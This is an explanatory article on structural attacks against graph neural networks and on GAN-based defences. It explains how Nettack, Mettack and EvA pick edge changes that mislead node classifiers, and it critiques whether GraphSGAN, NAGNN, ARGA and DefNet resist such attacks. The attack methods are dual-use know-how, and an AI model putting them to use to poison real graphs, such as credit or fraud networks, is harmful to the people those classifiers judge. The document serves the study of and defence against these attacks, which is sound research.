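# Defending graph neural networks against structural attacks with generator-discriminator training

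## Structural attacks on graph neural networks and two meanings of adversarial training

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node in a graph from the features of the node and its neighbours. GNNs assign scientific papers to topics, predict the customer type of users in online shops and help lenders score credit. Because each prediction depends on a node's neighbours, anyone who can add or delete a few edges may be able to change it. For example, a fraudster can fake connections to customers with good credit. A structural attack is a change to a graph's edges intended to cause wrong predictions. One family of defences borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial data and a second learns to distinguish it from real data.

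### Graphs and graph convolution

A graph with $N$ nodes has an $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, $X$, holds one row of features for each node. In Cora-ML, a citation network used throughout this literature, the nodes are 2,810 papers, the 7,981 edges are citations, and the features record which words occur in each abstract. Node classification means predicting the classes of all nodes (here, the papers' topics) from the known classes of a few.

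The usual baseline is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced. One of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(\hat A\,H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),\qquad \hat A_{ij}=\frac{\tilde A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}},\qquad \tilde A=A+I .$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so its own features count too. $d_i$ is the number of node $i$'s neighbours plus one. $H^{(l)}$ holds one vector per node, starting from $H^{(0)}=X$. The layer multiplies every vector by the same learned weights $W^{(l)}$, combines each node's result with those of its neighbours using the fixed coefficients in $\hat A$, and applies a non-linear function $\sigma$, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With two layers, a node's output depends on everything up to two steps away.

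A toy example shows the weakness. Each node has a single number, the layer takes the unweighted average of a node's own value and its neighbours' values, and the classifier labels the node positive if that average is above zero. A node with value 0.2 and neighbours at 1 and 0.5 averages $(0.2+1+0.5)/3\approx 0.57$, so the classifier labels it positive. If an attacker connects it to two more nodes at −1 and −1.2, the average falls to $(0.2+1+0.5-1-1.2)/5=-0.1$ and the prediction flips, although the node's own value is still 0.2.

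Averaging over neighbours normally helps because linked nodes in many graphs tend to belong to the same class, a property called homophily. An attacker can use homophily to decide where to add false edges. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *TopFeaRe* that graph attacks usually link nodes that are dissimilar in structure or meaning.

### What the attacker may do

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A poisoning attack changes the graph on which the model trains, which corrupts the weights it learns. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to anticipate what the model will learn from the altered graph, but it tends to do more damage to undefended models. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-tested seven attacks on nodes that the models had classified correctly. On three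 homophilous graphs and four undefended models, a single change by Nettack (described below) caused errors on an average of 27.76% of the target nodes under evasion and 32.48% under poisoning.

Some attackers want a wrong prediction for one particular node, and others want to lower accuracy over the whole graph. An attacker can target a node directly by editing its edges, or indirectly by changing only other nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) calls the indirect form an influencer attack. It is possible because a GNN's prediction for a node can depend on nodes more than one edge away. Attackers can also alter node features or inject new nodes, but *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) reports that edge changes are more effective, at least for poisoning.

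Every attack works within a budget, the number or share of edges that the attacker may change. If $A'$ is the altered adjacency matrix, the constraint reads

$$\sum_{i<j}\left|A_{ij}-A'_{ij}\right|\le\Delta .$$

In the toy example, a budget of one is too small because the best single change, a new edge to the node at −1.2, leaves the average at 0.125. Attacks on the whole graph usually get a budget set as a percentage of the existing edges. Five per cent of Cora-ML's edges is about 400 changes, and papers in that dataset have fewer than six neighbours on average, so an attacker could rewire many neighbourhoods completely. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for allowing this and add a local budget, which limits the changes at each node.

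Attackers also differ in what they know. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, the training data and the labels. A gray-box attacker has the data and labels but not the parameters, so they train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and use it to compute the attack. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels and can only query the model for its outputs. The distinction between static and adaptive attacks matters more for judging defences. Attackers compute a static attack without taking the defence into account, usually on an undefended surrogate, but design an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defence. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), a defence paper, considers both a gray-box poisoning attack and a white-box adaptive one.

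### How Nettack and Mettack choose edges

Nettack, the attack of Zügner and colleagues, targets one node at a time. It first trains a simplified two-layer GCN without the non-linear step in the middle, so that the class scores are just $\hat A^2XW$. For the target node $v$ with original class $c_0$, it measures

$$\max_{c\neq c_0}\,[\hat A^2XW]_{vc}-[\hat A^2XW]_{vc_0},$$

the lead of the best wrong class over the original one. A positive value means that the surrogate now misclassifies the target. Nettack computes this lead exactly for each permitted edge flip, carries out the flip that raises it most, and repeats until it has used up the budget. (It scores feature changes in the same way and takes whichever is better.) In the toy example this procedure would first add the edge to −1.2 and then, with a second change, delete the edge to 1, which brings the average to −0.17, lower than the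 two added edges did. Exact scoring is affordable because one flip alters few entries of $\hat A^2$, and a formula updates each of them in constant time. A statistical test rules out flips that would visibly disturb the graph's degree distribution, the pattern of how many neighbours its nodes have. The experimenters gave each target a budget of its degree plus two, and retrained the victim after the attack. On Cora-ML the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes left it at 0.61, and the influencer version of Nettack at 0.67.

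Mettack, also spelled Metattack, is a poisoning attack that lowers accuracy over the whole graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, like the learning rate. The attack differentiates through all the training steps of a surrogate model to obtain the meta-gradient, which measures how the loss after training would respond to a small change in each entry of the matrix. Since the attacker lacks the test labels, the most effective variant first predicts them with the surrogate and then tries to increase the loss computed with those predicted labels. Mettack scores each pair of nodes by multiplying the meta-gradient of the attacker's objective at $A_{uv}$ by $1-2A_{uv}$, which gives the correct sign for both deletions and insertions. It flips the highest-scoring pair that respects the constraints,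 retrains the surrogate on the changed graph and repeats. With 5% of edges changed, a GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. On Citeseer, another citation network, the GCN did worse than a classifier that ignored the edges.

Zügner and Günnemann also found that about 80% of Mettack's changes on Cora-ML were edge insertions, most of them between nodes of different classes. When they took weights trained on the clean graph and applied them to a poisoned graph with a quarter of its edges modified, accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. Weights trained on the poisoned graph reached only 0.52, even when tested on the clean graph. The attack therefore works mainly by corrupting what the model learns in training, so a defence that cleans the graph only at test time would come too late.

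### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Both attacks are still in use. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) reports defence results under Mettack, and *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses the meta-gradient to attack models that predict missing edges. But the attacks' strength depends a good deal on the graph. In evasion tests by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack was the best of seven attacks in 36 of 48 cases on homophilous graphs with budgets of two to five edges. On heterophilous graphs, where linked nodes often differ in class, it came second to last on average. With a budget of one edge on the Squirrel graph, it misled a GCN on 1.87% of targets, compared with 62.40% for FGA, a simpler attack that follows the model's gradient.

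Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with many neighbours are hard to attack even without a defence, with misclassification rates between 0.05 and 0.28. They argue that the usual way of picking targets underrepresents these nodes and so exaggerates how fragile GNNs are. Nettack's original tests showed only a slight effect of degree, probably in large part because they allowed more changes at nodes with more neighbours, while the newer experiments allowed at most five. Graph size also limits the attacks, and only three of the seven finished within 120 hours on a citation graph of 169,343 nodes.

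Attacks can still get stronger. Most of them follow gradients, and a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to one entry of $A$, whereas a real attacker flips whole edges, several at once. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) presents an evasion attack that doesn't use gradients. It keeps a population of candidate sets of edge flips and ranks them by how far they lower the model's accuracy. It then recombines the best sets, mutates some of their edges at random and repeats. On average, this lowered accuracy by about a further 11% compared with PRBCD, a gradient method that was the best previous attack. On single targets, PRBCD did better with one edge flip and EvA did better with two or more, which fits the explanation that gradients miss how flips interact. EvA needs a great many queries to the model, which not every attacker could make, but this hardly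 matters for testing a defence. A model that withstands Nettack or PRBCD may still fail against a stronger search such as EvA.

### Test nodes inside and outside the training graph

Cora-ML and similar datasets each consist of one graph, and most experiments use them in a transductive setting, where the training graph includes the test nodes with their features and edges but without their labels. In inductive learning, the test nodes join the graph only after training, as new papers join a citation network.

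The difference determines what an evasion test can show. Gosch and colleagues point out that in the transductive setting a defender could store the clean training graph and, at test time, substitute it for whatever graph arrives. The predictions would be the same with or without an attack, so by the usual measure the model would be perfectly robust. It would lose no accuracy, but it would not have learned to recognise or resist false edges. A trained network may do something similar without anyone noticing, by memorising the answers for nodes it has already seen.

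Storing the clean graph doesn't help in inductive learning, because genuine new edges arrive together with the forged ones and the stored graph contains neither. It doesn't help against poisoning either, because the attacker alters the graph before training and the defender has no clean copy to store. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran their main tests inductively to rule out this trick, but the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues is transductive. Evasion results from transductive tests therefore deserve some suspicion, whatever the defence.

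### Two things called adversarial training

The word "adversarial" covers two largely unrelated lines of work. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) introduces attacks as "another class of adversarial methods", and "adversarial training" can refer to either class.

In the security sense, it means training on attacked inputs. The objective, in the form that Gosch and colleagues use, is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{A'\in\mathcal B_\Delta(A)}\;\sum_{i\in L}\ell\big(f_\theta(A',X)_i,\,y_i\big).$$

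Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $y_i$ is the correct class of node $i$, and the loss $\ell$ is large when the prediction $f_\theta(A',X)_i$ is wrong. The set $\mathcal B_\Delta(A)$ contains every graph within $\Delta$ edge changes of the original. The inner maximization finds the edge changes that most increase the current model's loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for graphs of realistic size, so each training iteration runs an attack on the current model and then takes a training step on the resulting graph. A common choice of attack is the projected gradient attack of *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019), which lets each edge flip take a fractional value, follows the gradient and keeps the total within the budget. Training on attacked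 graphs in this way is worst-case adversarial training, and making it work on graphs has proved difficult.

The other sense comes from GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into artificial data, and a discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that its input is real. Their shared objective is

$$\min_G\;\max_D\;\;\mathbb E_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb E_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big],$$

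where $x$ is a real example and $\mathbb E$ denotes an average. The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real examples a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0. The generator can influence only the second term, and it lowers that term by producing examples that the discriminator takes for real. If the generator came to reproduce the distribution of the real data exactly, the best the discriminator could do would be to answer ½ every time.

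Both formulas contain a minimum and a maximum, but their adversaries have different goals. The adversary in worst-case training is rewarded when the classifier errs, while a GAN's generator is rewarded when its output looks real. The budget also limits the worst-case adversary to graphs close to the real one. The basic GAN objective includes no term for edges, a budget or the classifier's mistakes. In the toy example, a worst-case adversary with two changes would delete the edge to 1 and add the one to −1.2. A generator trained on similar nodes might produce a node at 0.3 with neighbours at 0.6 and 0.9, which is plausible and harmless. Training against such a generator may still make a classifier harder to attack, for instance by changing its class boundaries, but the objective does not guarantee it.

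What such a defence can learn therefore depends heavily on which inputs its discriminator has to tell apart. In designs that treat generated nodes as an extra class, the discriminator is also the classifier, and it sorts real nodes into their ordinary classes and generated nodes into the extra one. DefNet's discriminator compares embeddings from the clean graph with embeddings from an attacked graph, where embeddings are the vectors that a GNN computes for the nodes. AN-GCN compares real and generated node positions, where a node's position is its row in the matrix of eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. In its simplest form, the Laplacian has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal and −1 wherever two nodes share an edge.

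## Generated nodes as an extra class for the classifier

A discriminator that also serves as the classifier needs more outputs than one in an ordinary GAN. For real data with $K$ classes, it has $K+1$ outputs, one for each class and one for generated data. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Odena, 2016) and *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) both proposed this for images, to improve semi-supervised learning, in which a few examples have labels and most do not. Node classification is usually semi-supervised too. Experiments on the citation network Cora, a close relative of Cora-ML, typically train on 20 labelled papers per class.

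### The K+1 loss

The discriminator computes a score $s_k(x)$ for every class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1}e^{s_j(x)}},\qquad s_{K+1}(x)=0 .$$

Subtracting the same number from all scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so fixing the extra class's score at zero loses nothing. The discriminator then minimises

$$L_D=-\mathbb E_{\text{labelled}}\log P(y\mid x,\,y\le K)\;-\;\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\log P(y\le K\mid x)\;-\;\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}\log P(K+1\mid x).$$

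The first term is the usual classification loss, computed over the real classes only. The second increases when the discriminator classifies real data as generated. It needs no labels, so unlabelled nodes contribute to training through it. The third increases when the discriminator classifies generated data as real.

Suppose there are two real classes, and a real node of class 1 gets scores of 2 for class 1, −1 for class 2 and 0 for the generated class. The exponentials are 7.39, 0.37 and 1, so the node has a probability of 0.844 of belonging to class 1 and 0.114 of belonging to the generated class. Its loss is $-\log 0.844\approx 0.17$, of which 0.05 comes from possible confusion with class 2 and 0.12 from possible confusion with generated nodes. Without a label, the node would contribute only the 0.12. If a generated node has scores of 1, −1 and 0, the discriminator assigns the generated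 class a probability of only 0.245, for a loss of 1.41. If training lowers the first score from 1 to −1, the loss drops to 0.55. Generated nodes therefore push down the scores of all the real classes in the region where they lie, so their effect on the classifier depends on their location.

### Why the generator should not copy the data

*Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) proved that a perfectly realistic generator is useless for improving the classifier. The discriminator's probability that $x$ is real equals $Z/(Z+1)$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{s_k(x)}$ over the real classes. Against a perfect generator, the optimal probability is ½ everywhere, which requires $Z=1$. A sufficiently flexible classifier can satisfy this by shifting all of a node's real-class scores by the same amount. The real node above has scores 2 and −1, and subtracting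 2.05 from both gives $Z\approx1$ without changing the predicted class or the gap between the scores. Any solution of the ordinary supervised problem, however badly it generalises, can therefore be shifted to be optimal for the $K+1$ loss while making the same class predictions.

This agrees with an observation that Salimans and colleagues made but could not explain. One of their training techniques produced handwritten digits so realistic that human judges could tell them from real ones only 52.4% of the time, but it did not work at all for training a classifier. Another technique, feature matching, trains the generator only to reproduce the average of the discriminator's internal features. It produced visibly fake digits but a very good classifier.

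Dai and colleagues argue that a useful generator, which they call a complement generator, covers the sparse regions between the classes. The toy example from the previous section can show why this helps. Suppose the averages its classifier uses lie between 0.4 and 1.6 for the positive class and between −1.6 and −0.4 for the negative class, but only two nodes have labels, at 1.5 and −0.5. A classifier that puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0.5, misclassifies the positive nodes between 0.4 and 0.5.

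If generated nodes fill the gap from −0.4 to 0.4, a classifier that has learned its training data must give both real classes scores below zero throughout the gap, and at least one of them a score above zero at every real node. The negative class has a score above zero at the labelled node at −0.5. If its score were also above zero at an unlabelled node at 0.45, a linear score would be above zero everywhere in between, including the gap, which contradicts the first condition. The positive class must therefore have the higher score at 0.45, and the boundary must lie inside the gap (at 0 if the two scores are equally steep). The general proof uses the same argument in a space of learned features, assuming that the classes are separate and that each dense region contains a labelled example.

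A better-placed boundary can make an attack harder. The node with value 0.2 and neighbours at 1 and 0.5 averages 0.57, and the best single edge change brings it to 0.125. This crosses a boundary at 0.5, but a boundary at 0 requires a second change. The added difficulty is limited by how far the boundary moves, and an attacker with a slightly larger budget of edge changes can still succeed.

Learned generators only approximate the ideal. In two-dimensional tests, Dai and colleagues obtained almost perfect boundaries when they built the complement by hand, sampling points uniformly from a box and removing those that fell on the data. With feature matching, many generated points landed on the real data, and in high-dimensional experiments the generator sometimes collapsed to a few spots and left parts of the gap empty, where the loss does not determine the prediction. However, covering the whole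 gap may not be necessary. According to *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020), it is enough for some generated point's features to be a linear combination of the features of two real points, at least one of them labelled, which an imperfect generator can easily provide.

### GraphSGAN and the gap between subgraphs

Ding, Tang and Zhang (2018), in *Semi-supervised Learning on Graphs with Generative Adversarial Nets*, applied the idea to graphs with a model called GraphSGAN. They started from label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along edges. When a few edges link two densely connected groups of nodes, labels can spread from one group into the other. GraphSGAN places generated nodes in the "density gap" between the groups to reduce this spread.

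GraphSGAN first represents each node as a vector. It mixes the node's features with the average features of its neighbours, then joins the result to a vector that the embedding algorithm LINE computes from the edges. The later steps do not use the edges. The generator and the classifier are both ordinary multilayer networks, and the generator turns Gaussian noise into vectors of the same form as those of the real nodes. The classifier's objective adds two terms to the $K+1$ loss. One favours a definite class for each unlabelled node, and the other spreads the nodes' internal representations apart. The generator uses feature matching, which draws its output towards the centre of the real data in the classifier's last hidden layer. In that layer, the classifier arranges the classes in clusters around the centre, leaving a gap between them there.

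In the original experiments, GraphSGAN classified 83.0% of test papers correctly on Cora and 73.1% on Citeseer. A GCN reached 80.1% and 67.9%, and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, reached 83.0% and 72.5%. But in the later experiments on NAGNN, described below, GraphSGAN scored only 79.2% and 67.4%, and the GCN beat it on both datasets. GraphSGAN's accuracy also varied more between runs than the GCN's, which its inventors attribute to the instability of GAN training.

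Their theoretical analysis is more interesting for defence than the accuracy figures. It concerns a simpler model that is penalised for every edge whose endpoints get different labels. Each penalty has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the endpoints' degrees. Ding and colleagues call a node marginal if it has a neighbour of another class, and they attach generated nodes only to marginal nodes, which raises those nodes' degrees. If two marginal nodes of different classes each have four neighbours, the edge between them has weight 1/4, and adding twelve generated neighbours to each node reduces it to 1/16. An edge from one of them to a non-marginal node of degree four falls only from 1/4 to 1/8. Edges between classes therefore lose influence relative to edges within classes, and with enough generated nodes the model provably classifies every node correctly.

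Discounting edges between classes might help defend against forged edges, which mostly join nodes of different classes, but the proof depends on two assumptions. It assumes that every marginal node keeps a link to a non-marginal node of its own class, and that the generator attaches its nodes only at true class boundaries. An attacker can remove the necessary links, or make a node's remaining neighbours marginal by giving them false edges too. The proof also uses a simplified model that adds generated nodes to the graph, which GraphSGAN never does. A structural attack would change the LINE vectors and averaged features before they reached the generator and classifier, and training does not correct them.

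### NAGNN, where generated nodes have neighbours

A GNN can't process GraphSGAN's generated nodes because they are only vectors, with no neighbours to average over. In 2021, Liu, Fang and colleagues solved this problem in *Neighbor-Anchoring Adversarial Graph Neural Networks*. Their model, NAGNN, gives each generated node the neighbours of a real one.

1. It picks a labelled node $v$ of class $y$ as the reference. The generated node $\hat v$ gets exactly the same neighbours as $v$.
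2. It averages the features of those neighbours and adds a little Gaussian noise. A small network turns the result into a feature vector for $\hat v$. The generator never receives the features of $v$ itself at this step, although pre-training has taught it to reproduce real nodes' features from those of their neighbours.
3. The discriminator, a GCN or a GAT with $K+1$ outputs, computes embeddings for real and generated nodes by the same neighbourhood averaging. It trains on the labelled nodes and on ten generated nodes for each of them, with half weight on the generated part of the loss.
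4. The generator minimises $-\log P(y\mid\hat v)$. Its loss falls when the discriminator assigns the generated node to the reference node's own class. For the generated node with scores 1, −1 and 0, a reference node of class 1 would make this loss 0.41.
5. The two networks alternate, with twenty rounds of training for the discriminator and then ten for the generator, until the model converges.

Because $v$ and $\hat v$ share their neighbours, they can differ only in their own features. Their embeddings therefore tend to be close, which places generated nodes at the edge of a class instead of anywhere between classes. In a test without the borrowed neighbours, generated nodes spread more evenly over the whole space and accuracy fell.

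Liu and colleagues formalise the benefit with an error bound. They consider all classifiers that label the training nodes correctly and put every generated node in the extra class, and they assume that one of these labels every node in the graph correctly. A given classifier's error can't exceed its disagreement with that ideal one. Since nobody knows which one is ideal, the bound is the largest disagreement with any classifier in the set. Now suppose that every generated node's embedding is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some labelled node's embedding. A classifier in the set must give each real class a score below zero at the generated node, so its score for the correct class at the nearby labelled node can't be much above zero. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes this condition stricter and leaves fewer classifiers in the set, so the bound falls or stays the same.

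The theorem does not quantify how far the bound falls, and it concerns nodes from the original graph with their original edges. The inequality that shrinks the set of classifiers also forces the border of the generated class close to the labelled nodes, so an attack that shifts a labelled node's embedding only slightly could move it across that border. The effect then depends on whether the system reports "generated" or falls back on the best real class, and the theorem covers neither case.

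Liu and colleagues measured the following accuracies, in per cent and averaged over ten runs, on four citation networks with 20 labelled nodes per class and 1,000 test nodes. NAGCN is NAGNN with a GCN as the discriminator, and NAGAT is NAGNN with a GAT.

| Dataset | GCN | NAGCN | GAT | NAGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
| Citeseer | 70.4 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 72.9 |
| Pubmed | 78.9 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
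| DBLP | 61.7 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 71.8 |

NAGAT's reported average gains of 3.3% over GCN and 1.7% over GAT are relative. The absolute gains are 2.2 and 1.2 percentage points, and more than half of each comes from DBLP, the smallest of the four graphs. Without DBLP, the gain over GAT is about half a point. The gain over GCN rises slightly as labels become scarcer, from 3.3% with 20 labels per class to 3.8% with 10, as one would expect of a method that improves poorly determined boundaries.

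### Discriminators that match a prior distribution

Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, distinguish GAN-based graph methods that generate fake nodes or edges from those that smooth the embeddings towards a chosen distribution, called a prior. The best-known example of prior matching is the adversarially regularised graph autoencoder (ARGA), which Pan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Regularized Graph Autoencoder for Graph Embedding*, introduced. A two-layer GCN, the encoder, computes an embedding $z_i$ for each node. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the graph by predicting an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ with probability $\sigma(z_i^\top z_j)$, where $\sigma$ here is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$. Meanwhile a discriminator learns to separate the embeddings from random samples of a Gaussian distribution:

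$$\min_{\text{encoder}}\;\max_D\;\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\log D(z)\big]+\mathbb E_{i}\big[\log\big(1-D(z_i)\big)\big].$$

The Gaussian samples serve as the real data and the embeddings as the generated data, so the encoder acts as the generator. A variant called ARVGA uses a variational encoder, which outputs a distribution for each node instead of a single vector. The follow-up paper, *Learning Graph Embedding with Adversarial Training Methods* (2019), also tests a uniform prior. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* describes adversarial network embedding, which adds the same kind of discriminator to older embedding methods such as DeepWalk.

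Pan and colleagues want the prior to give the embeddings some structure, because unregularised autoencoders often do little more than copy their input and perform poorly on sparse, noisy graphs. They call the result a "robust embedding". But the prior seems unlikely to stop a forged edge. Suppose two nodes of different classes have embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The decoder gives an edge between them a probability of 0.27. If an attacker adds that edge before training, the reconstruction loss for the pair is 1.31, and the encoder can cut it to 0.31 by moving the second node to (1, 0). A standard Gaussian has the same density at both points, so the prior does little to prevent the move. The discriminator constrains the overall distribution of embeddings, and a few nodes can change places with little effect on that distribution.

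### From robust representations to resistance against attacks

All these papers link adversarial training with robustness in some form, but they use the word in different senses. For Liu and colleagues it means good accuracy with few labels and less variation between runs. They distinguish NAGNN from methods that defend against attacks by trying to undo the effect of malicious changes to a graph. NAGNN aims at better representations and does not assume that anyone has modified the graph. The experiments on NAGNN and GraphSGAN include no attacks, and Pan and colleagues evaluated ARGA on link prediction, clustering and visualisation. Others may have attacked these models since, but the original experiments do not measure how many false edges any of them withstands.

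The training data are another reason for doubt, especially about NAGNN. Its discriminator learns to recognise nodes with artificial features and genuine neighbours, but a structural attack leaves a node's features intact and gives it false neighbours. In the toy example, the reference node has value 0.2 and averages 0.57 with its neighbours. A generated node with the same neighbours might start at their mean, 0.75, and would then also average 0.75. The two-edge attack lowers the reference node's average to −0.1, far from both, so training on this pair teaches the discriminator little about the attacked node. Poisoning makes the problem worse because it puts the forged edges in the training graph. The loss then treats nodes with forged neighbours as real, and generated nodes are given the same forged neighbours. DefNet's discriminator at least trains on the right kind of input, because it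 receives embeddings from an attacked graph.

Measurements on GraphSGAN by Ding and colleagues point to another difficulty. They found a correlation above 0.6 between how steeply the classifier's highest class probability changes with its input and how likely the classifier considered the same node to be generated. The function was flat for nodes well inside their class and steep for marginal nodes, as the design intends, because the boundary is supposed to run through the gap between classes. Flatness in the interior should help against small changes. But an attacker who links a node to another class makes it marginal by definition and may push its input towards the steep region, where further changes have a large effect. The $K+1$ loss moves boundaries into sparse regions but does not require predictions to stay constant when an input changes. Dai and colleagues draw a similar contrast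 between their own method and virtual adversarial training, which explicitly smooths the predictions around each input.

The extra class might still help detect attacks. In the toy example, one false edge leaves the average at 0.125, in the region that generated nodes fill, so the classifier would assign the attacked node to the extra class instead of the negative class. A system could then withhold its prediction. But false alarms are likely, because GraphSGAN's classifier at times during training also gave unattacked marginal nodes a raised probability of being generated. An attacker who adds a second false edge can also move the node all the way across the gap.

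The most closely related method with results under attack is *DefenseVGAE* (2020), a defence built on a variational graph autoencoder, the model to which ARVGA adds a discriminator. Its experiments include poisoning by Metattack (spelled Mettack in the previous section) with budgets from 1% to 5% of the edges. DefenseVGAE beat all the competing methods at every budget on Citeseer, and at 1%, 3% and 4% on Cora. An autoencoder can therefore reduce the damage from a standard attack without a discriminator. Testing whether the discriminator adds protection would require running the variational autoencoder and ARVGA on the same attacked graphs.

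## Separating clean node embeddings from attacked ones

Unlike GraphSGAN, NAGNN and ARGA, DefNet trains its discriminator on attacked graphs. Wang, Chen and colleagues designed it to strengthen an existing GNN (*Adversarial Defense Framework for Graph Neural Network*, 2019). They tested it on the GCN and on GraphSAGE, which samples a node's neighbours at random and joins their combined vector to the node's own. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) presented a revised version, ContrastNet, in *Towards Robust Graph Neural Networks via Adversarial Contrastive Learning*.

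DefNet changes the encoder, the part of a GNN that computes the embeddings, and then trains it with a conditional GAN, in which the generator and discriminator both receive extra information, here a summary of the whole graph.

### The altered encoder

Each layer first takes the plain mean of the neighbours' vectors,

$$\hat a_v^{(k)}=\frac{1}{|N_v|}\sum_{u\in N_v}h_u^{(k-1)},$$

where $N_v$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $h_u^{(k-1)}$ is the vector of node $u$ from the previous layer. Other GNNs take the sum or the largest value instead. If the toy node with neighbours at 1 and 0.5 gets a forged neighbour at 3, the maximum rises from 1 to 3 and the sum from 1.5 to 4.5, but the mean rises only from 0.75 to 1.5. The mean is still not very robust, because a single extreme neighbour can move it any distance. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks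 Robust?*, describe a defence that replaces the usual weighted mean with a smoothed median. A GCN already takes a weighted average, so this first change should make little difference to it.

The second change is to add dense connections, an idea from the image network DenseNet. Each layer joins the new mean to the node's vectors from all earlier layers:

$$a_v^{(k)}=\big[\hat a_v^{(k)};\,h_v^{(k-1)};\,\dots;\,h_v^{(1)}\big].$$

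The number of nodes that influence a node's vector can grow exponentially with the number of layers, which gives an attacker more places to interfere. Dense connections let later layers use vectors computed from a smaller neighbourhood. This should help most when the forged edges are some distance from the target. If the attacker changes the target's own edges, as in the main tests of DefNet, the first layer averages over false neighbours, so every vector in the list is affected. A structural attack can't alter the node's own features, but the published formula doesn't include them in the list, which goes back only to $h_v^{(1)}$. Unless the code adds an edge from each node to itself, those features reach the node's embedding only through its neighbours.

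Finally, each layer computes $h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(k)}a_v^{(k)})$ with far fewer outputs than inputs, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Wang and colleagues justify this bottleneck with a theoretical result that neural networks become more vulnerable as their input dimension grows. The result probably doesn't carry over to structural attacks, because the bottleneck only shortens the vectors inside the network. The attacker changes edges, and can still choose from almost four million pairs of nodes in Cora.

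In tests under Nettack, the mean did better than the sum and the maximum, dense connections better than the alternatives, and narrow layers better than wide ones. The measure was the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class.

### Scoring a node against the whole graph

The second part of DefNet uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to give high scores to pairs that belong together and low scores to pairs that don't. The pair here consists of a node's embedding and a summary vector $s$, which DefNet computes by averaging the embeddings of all $N$ nodes:

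$$s=\sigma\!\Big(W_r\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i\Big),\qquad D(h_v\mid s)=\sigma\!\big(h_v^\top W_D\,s\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $W_r$ and $W_D$ are learned matrices. $D$ is called a bilinear score because, before the logistic function, it is linear in the embedding and in the summary separately. If $h'_v$ is the embedding of node $v$ in an attacked copy of the graph, the objective is

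$$\min_G\;\max_D\;\;\mathbb E\big[\log D(h_v\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\log\big(1-D(G(h'_v\mid s))\big)\big].$$

The discriminator is trained to give clean embeddings a score near 1 and the generator's output a score near 0. The summary serves as a reference because an attack on a few edges hardly changes it. For example, if a forged edge changes one coordinate of the embeddings of 50 nodes in Cora by 1 each, the average of that coordinate over all 2,810 nodes changes by at most 0.018.

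*Deep Graph Infomax* (2018) had already used the same bilinear score to compare nodes with an averaged summary, though it warned that a simple average would probably work less well on larger graphs. DefNet's main addition is to take the mismatched pairs from attacked graphs. *Deep Graph Infomax* took them from other sources, such as another randomly chosen training graph in its experiments with several graphs.

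On a single graph, all nodes share the same summary, so at any training step $W_Ds$ is one fixed vector $w$ and DefNet's discriminator computes the score $\sigma(h_v^\top w)$. This makes it a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin. In the toy example, clean nodes average around 1 or −1 and attacked nodes often fall in between, so no single threshold on that average can separate the two groups. The encoder would have to provide another coordinate that distinguishes nodes with mixed neighbourhoods, which a network with several layers can learn to do.

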